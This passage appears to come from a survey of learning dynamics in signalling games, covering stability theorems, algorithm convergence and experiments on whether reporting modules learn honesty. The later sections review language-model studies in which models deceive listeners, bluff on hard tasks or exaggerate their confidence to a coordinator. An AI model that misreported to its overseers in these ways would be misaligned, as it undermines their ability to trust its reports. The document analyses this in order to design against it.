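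Now suppose that the module starts out always lying and the coordinator starts out always assuming the opposite of what it hears. Each of the two types would gain 1/2 by switching to the truth. But the coordinator is currently right every time, so it would lose 1 after each of the two messages by taking them literally. The gains from moving towards the honest equilibrium therefore add up to 1 − 2 = −1.

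The Minty condition requires that this sum never be negative, wherever the players start, so the example violates it. The other usual condition, monotonicity, requires that the combined gain from a joint change of strategy never grow as the players make that change. Monotonicity implies the Minty condition at every equilibrium, so it fails here too.

The condition fails because it has to hold everywhere, and the coordinator's payoff initially favours the wrong reading of the messages. The players still learn. The module becomes more truthful because telling the truth earns it a higher payoff, and once most messages are true, the coordinator gains by believing them.

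Bayes' rule adds another complication. When a message is rare, a small change in the sender's strategy can have a large effect on what the coordinator gains from each action, which doesn't happen in games without hidden types. If both types send "A" once in a thousand times, the coordinator learns nothing from it. If type A starts sending it twice in a thousand times, the coordinator's belief that the sender is type A jumps from 1/2 to 2/3 after that message. If neither type ever sends it, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the coordinator should believe after seeing it.

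### Stability close to an equilibrium

Since no general guarantee covers every starting point, Sahitaj and colleagues look at starting points near an equilibrium. They call an equilibrium variationally stable if moving towards it from any nearby combination of strategies yields a strictly positive combined gain. Their main theorem is that an equilibrium in which the sender uses every message is variationally stable exactly when it is strict. Their games have as many messages as types, so a strict equilibrium that uses every message must be separating.

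The proof compares two effects. Let d be the players' distance from the equilibrium, found by adding up the differences in all their probabilities. This counts every mistake twice, because probability that moves to a wrong message also leaves the right one. The total misplaced probability is therefore d/2. Let δ be the least that any player loses by choosing a wrong message or action when the others follow the equilibrium. Misplaced probability then creates a pull back towards the equilibrium of at least δd/2. The other player's mistakes can weaken that pull, but by no more than Ld², where L measures how fast payoff differences can change. Close to the equilibrium, d² is much smaller than d, so the pull is positive whenever

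d < δ/(2L).

Strictness is also necessary, because a type that is indifferent between two messages can shift a little probability from one to the other and have no incentive to shift back.

L is the larger of two numbers. The first is the most that a change in the receiver's action can alter the sender's payoff. The second is twice the most that it can alter the receiver's payoff, divided by the probability of the rarest type. In the example, both payoffs can change by 1 and each type has probability 1/2, so L is 4. The coordinator loses 1 by acting against a truthful message and the module loses 2.5 by lying to a coordinator that believes it, so δ is 1. The formula therefore guarantees stability within a distance of 1/8, or about 0.06 of total misplaced probability. For instance, each type could lie 1.5% of the time and the coordinator could misread each message 1.5% of the time.

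This guarantee is very conservative. The module in the example always gains by telling the truth, and the coordinator gains by believing it as long as the two types' rates of lying add up to less than 1. Both players therefore gain by moving towards honesty as long as the total misplaced probability is below 1, which is 16 times the guaranteed limit. For the module that shares the coordinator's payoff, the formula gives a limit of about 0.03. That module's starting habits alone contributed 0.58, but it still learned to be honest when the coordinator began by using it half the time.

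The division by the probability of the rarest type reflects a real difficulty. Suppose type A occurs only 1% of the time. If type B mistakenly sends "A" on slightly more than 1% of its tasks, most "A" messages come from type B, and the coordinator does better by ignoring them. Learning is therefore most fragile for warnings of rare failures, which may be the reports the coordinator needs most.

### Which algorithms converge?

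Together with earlier work by Mertikopoulos and Zhou, the theorem implies that two families of algorithms, online mirror ascent and regularised dual averaging, converge to a strict separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it. The version of online mirror ascent that Sahitaj and colleagues test multiplies the probability of each message by exp(step size × payoff), then rescales the probabilities so they add to 1. With a step size of 1, if one message's payoff is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 at each step. Regularised dual averaging chooses a strategy from the sum of all past payoffs. Both use a regulariser to control how far the strategy moves. Unlike an entropy bonus in the objective, this regulariser does not shift the equilibrium.

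The evidence for two other algorithms, projected gradient ascent and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), comes only from experiments. Projected gradient ascent adds a multiple of the payoffs to the probabilities, then moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that developers have also used to fine-tune language models.

Sahitaj and colleagues prove that average play in what they call honest-signalling games approaches the honest equilibrium from any starting point if both players use algorithms that keep a certain kind of regret low. In these games, the worst payoff from telling the truth is higher than the best payoff from lying, and the coordinator has one best response to each truthful message. The guarantee concerns the average over all rounds, so the strategies themselves could keep changing.

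The condition on lying is strict. A module that earns a fee of 1 per use meets it only if a truthful report brings a bonus of more than 1, which outweighs anything the coordinator could do in response. Training is then certain to make the module honest, because the module never has to learn how the coordinator will react.

### Results by type of game

The experiments used seven benchmark games with two types, two messages and two actions. Each algorithm played each game 50 times from random starting points and 50 times from points near a chosen equilibrium. A run succeeded if it ended within 0.01 of an equilibrium in the target set. From random starting points, the success rates were:

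| Equilibria of the game | Projected gradient | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One pooling (two games) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pooling and separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two separating | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several pooling | 82% | 82% | 84% | 98% |
| One semi-separating | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

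Success here means reaching an equilibrium, which may not be an honest one. One game, a version of Spence's job market, has both pooling and separating equilibria. In the experiment, the separating equilibrium gives productive applicants a payoff of 1 and less productive ones 0, while pooling gives both 2. A run that ends in pooling counts as a success even though the employer learns nothing from the signal. In the game with two separating equilibria, one code gives the sender 4 and the reverse code gives 2. Both equilibria are strict, so learners that settle on the worse code stay there. Which equilibrium they reach depends on the starting point, not the algorithm.

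The game with a single separating equilibrium is also very easy. Its sender earns 2 for a truthful message whatever the receiver does, so it has no strategic problem to solve. And every algorithm except PPO received the exact expected payoff of each option, based on the correct Bayesian belief. PPO had to learn from 512 sampled plays per round.

In the game with several pooling equilibria, starting close to one of them lowered the success rate to between 48% and 56% for the first three algorithms and to 88% for PPO. Sahitaj and colleagues suggest that some of these runs started near the edge of the region that leads to an equilibrium and got stuck outside it.

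### When partial honesty is the best available

The semi-separating game comes from Kreps and Wilson's 1982 model of reputation. A firm faces a rival that can stay in the market or leave. With probability 0.4, the firm is a type that always fights. Otherwise it is ordinary. An ordinary firm earns 2 if it accommodates and the rival stays, 1 if it fights and the rival stays, and 4 if it fights and the rival leaves. In the only equilibrium, an ordinary firm fights two thirds of the time, and the rival stays after two thirds of fights.

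If an ordinary firm fights more often than it would in equilibrium, a fight is weak evidence that the firm is the fighting type, so the rival always stays and fighting is no longer worthwhile. If it fights less often, the rival always leaves after a fight, and fighting becomes worthwhile again. Learners that respond only to current payoffs keep cycling around the equilibrium. Optimistic mirror ascent takes an extra step in the latest direction to anticipate how payoffs will change, and it was the only algorithm that converged.

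Even this algorithm did worse in a larger version of the game with four types. All 50 runs from nearby starting points converged, but they took 6,033 to 10,630 steps, compared with a median of about 40 in the two-type game. From random starting points, 82% converged within 12,000 steps. The other three algorithms never converged.

Several mechanisms discussed earlier lead to equilibria of this kind. When a coordinator decides case by case whether to check a claim, weak modules lie one time in nine. In Arghal and colleagues' game, a patient strategic agent bluffs on some of its hard tasks because full honesty is not an equilibrium. If learning doesn't settle, the rate of lying keeps changing, and a coordinator that uses old records to estimate what "high" means may trust that report most just as lying becomes common.

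A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by committing the coordinator to a rule, such as a fixed rate of checks with a large enough penalty. Then only the module has to learn, and its best strategy stays the same.

### Learners with a conflict of interest

Early experiments suggested that agents with conflicting interests would not learn to communicate. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao and colleagues trained agents to divide a set of goods. Non-binding messages helped agents that were rewarded for each other's payoffs, but not self-interested agents. The self-interested agents learned to negotiate fairly only through binding proposals. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports similar failures among self-interested agents in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting against the group's interest. In 2021, however,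 Noukhovitch and colleagues trained neural networks on a circular version of Crawford and Sobel's game and found that the networks could learn to communicate despite some conflict of interest.

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, returned to the original game with much simpler learners. The sender has one of six types, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and can send one of six messages. The receiver chooses an action from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each learner keeps a table of how well each choice has done in each situation and usually picks the best one. It tries other choices less often over time and doesn't remember individual past rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias.

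With six types, the best equilibrium is easy to work out. Types form groups that share a message, and the strongest type in a group must not prefer the action that the next group gets. This requires each group to have at least 20b − 2 more types than the group below it, where b is the bias. The best equilibria are therefore:

| Bias b | Number of types in each group, weakest first | Receiver's average loss |
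|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 2, 4 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1, 5 | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | 6 (babbling) | 0.117 |

All the simulations converged, most of them to an exact equilibrium. In the rest, a player could have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by changing its strategy. When the bias was between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached either the best equilibrium or the second-best one. They tended to reach the second-best when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two.

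The learners did worse when the bias was small. Full revelation is an equilibrium at any bias up to 0.1, but they reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. At a bias of about 0.05, they settled on the equilibrium with groups of one, two and three states, so the receiver lost 0.017 instead of the zero possible under full revelation. More exploration brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

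Most of these results also held with other numbers of types and messages and with other payoff functions. Worryingly, in one variation where low types were more common than high ones, the receiver got a lower payoff than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the sender did better than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, but they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good actions and chose the one that suited the sender.

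### A receiver that adapts immediately

In *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), only the sender learns by trial and error. The receiver always knows the sender's current policy and plays the best response to it. This difference in the receiver changes the outcome considerably.

When the players share a goal and the receiver can adjust its action gradually, babbling cannot last. If one type starts to use a message slightly more often, the receiver's action after that message moves slightly towards that type. This rewards the sender, which then uses the message more. The two-type coordinator can't adjust gradually, because it can only use the module or take the fallback. A slightly informative report doesn't change its choice, so the module gets no reward for it. An approval threshold can therefore leave learners stuck in babbling even when they share a goal.

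Calvano and colleagues prove that any stable outcome between such partners conveys a lot of information. With 21 types, the players get at least 98% of what full revelation would add to their payoffs. But none of the main simulations reached 100%, even when they started from full revelation. While the sender is still exploring, the receiver treats extreme messages cautiously, so the sender learns to exaggerate. As a result, types near the ends of the scale come to share a message. Reducing exploration very slowly nearly always led to full revelation.

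When the sender wants higher actions than the receiver does, the sender's policy never settles. Calvano and colleagues prove that, again with 21 types, it cannot converge to any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria if the bias is above 0.025. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest types share one or more messages, while each lower type learns to imitate a type above it. The imitated types then switch to other messages. Eventually the lowest message goes almost unused, the receiver comes to associate it with an average type, and types near the middle of the scale start using it.

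These cycles carry more information than the best equilibrium and give both players higher payoffs, so failure to converge is not always bad for communication. But the receiver benefits because it always knows what each message currently means. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver that lags behind would learn less, and that communication might even collapse. A coordinator that relies on last month's success rates would lag in this way.

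The two studies probably reach different results because they treat rare messages differently. Condorelli and Furlan's learners eventually stop exploring, so a message that nobody sends keeps its old meaning. Calvano and colleagues' sender always explores a little, so the receiver keeps reinterpreting rare messages and the sender keeps finding new uses for them. Reducing exploration more slowly also made the sender worse off when there was a bias, although it helped partners with the same goal. A designer who doesn't know whether a component is biased therefore can't tell how quickly to reduce exploration.

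Calvano and colleagues also tested messages with natural meanings. They either penalized the sender slightly for departing from those meanings or assumed that some receivers take messages literally. The sender then learned to use the natural meanings, and the general patterns stayed the same. This is encouraging for components that report in ordinary language, though natural meanings don't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

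### From small games to language models

Recent experiments with language models mostly train only one side. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, for example, uses reinforcement learning to make a sender more persuasive while the receiver's parameters stay fixed. The sender therefore faces an ordinary optimisation problem, and the experiment can't show whether a receiver that also learned would keep believing the sender.

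*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) changes the reward instead. It finds that models deceive to some degree even under a neutral prompt, and that basing the reward on how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth reduces deception. This reward works like the truthfulness bonus in Sahitaj and colleagues' example, but the trainer must know the truth.

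Rewarding a model for outcomes does not always make it deceive more. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the model, before further training, deceived customers in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to. Further training that rewarded business results produced no clear increase. Fine-tuning on honest examples, combined with a reward for outcomes, lowered the rate to 40%. According to the paper, the null result may reflect the small scale of the training and how often the model received a reward, so it doesn't establish how the model would behave after longer training.

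*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) examines whether a sender and a receiver can learn to respond to each other, but its sender chooses only the probability with which it commits to telling the receiver the best action. The problem is harder for a component that can send any message and makes no commitment.

Language models also differ from the learners in these games in a way that affects whether the theorems apply. A tabular learner can change how it reports one type without changing how it reports the others, but a language model uses the same weights for every task. Training it to report weakness on one kind of task may therefore also change its reports on tasks where it is strong.

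A language model also has a different starting point. It has already learned what "high confidence" means, which may place it near an honest equilibrium. But earlier training may also have taught it to claim high confidence in everything, and if the coordinator has learned to ignore such claims, the model has no incentive to stop making them.

Finally, a model that can write any sentence has many ways to make the same claim. If the coordinator treats "I am confident" and "I am sure" alike, no equilibrium is strict and the stability theorem doesn't apply. Honesty can still be robust, because drifting between two phrases with the same meaning does no harm. A designer can remove most of these ties by requiring the model to choose from a few fixed confidence levels and having the coordinator respond differently to each.
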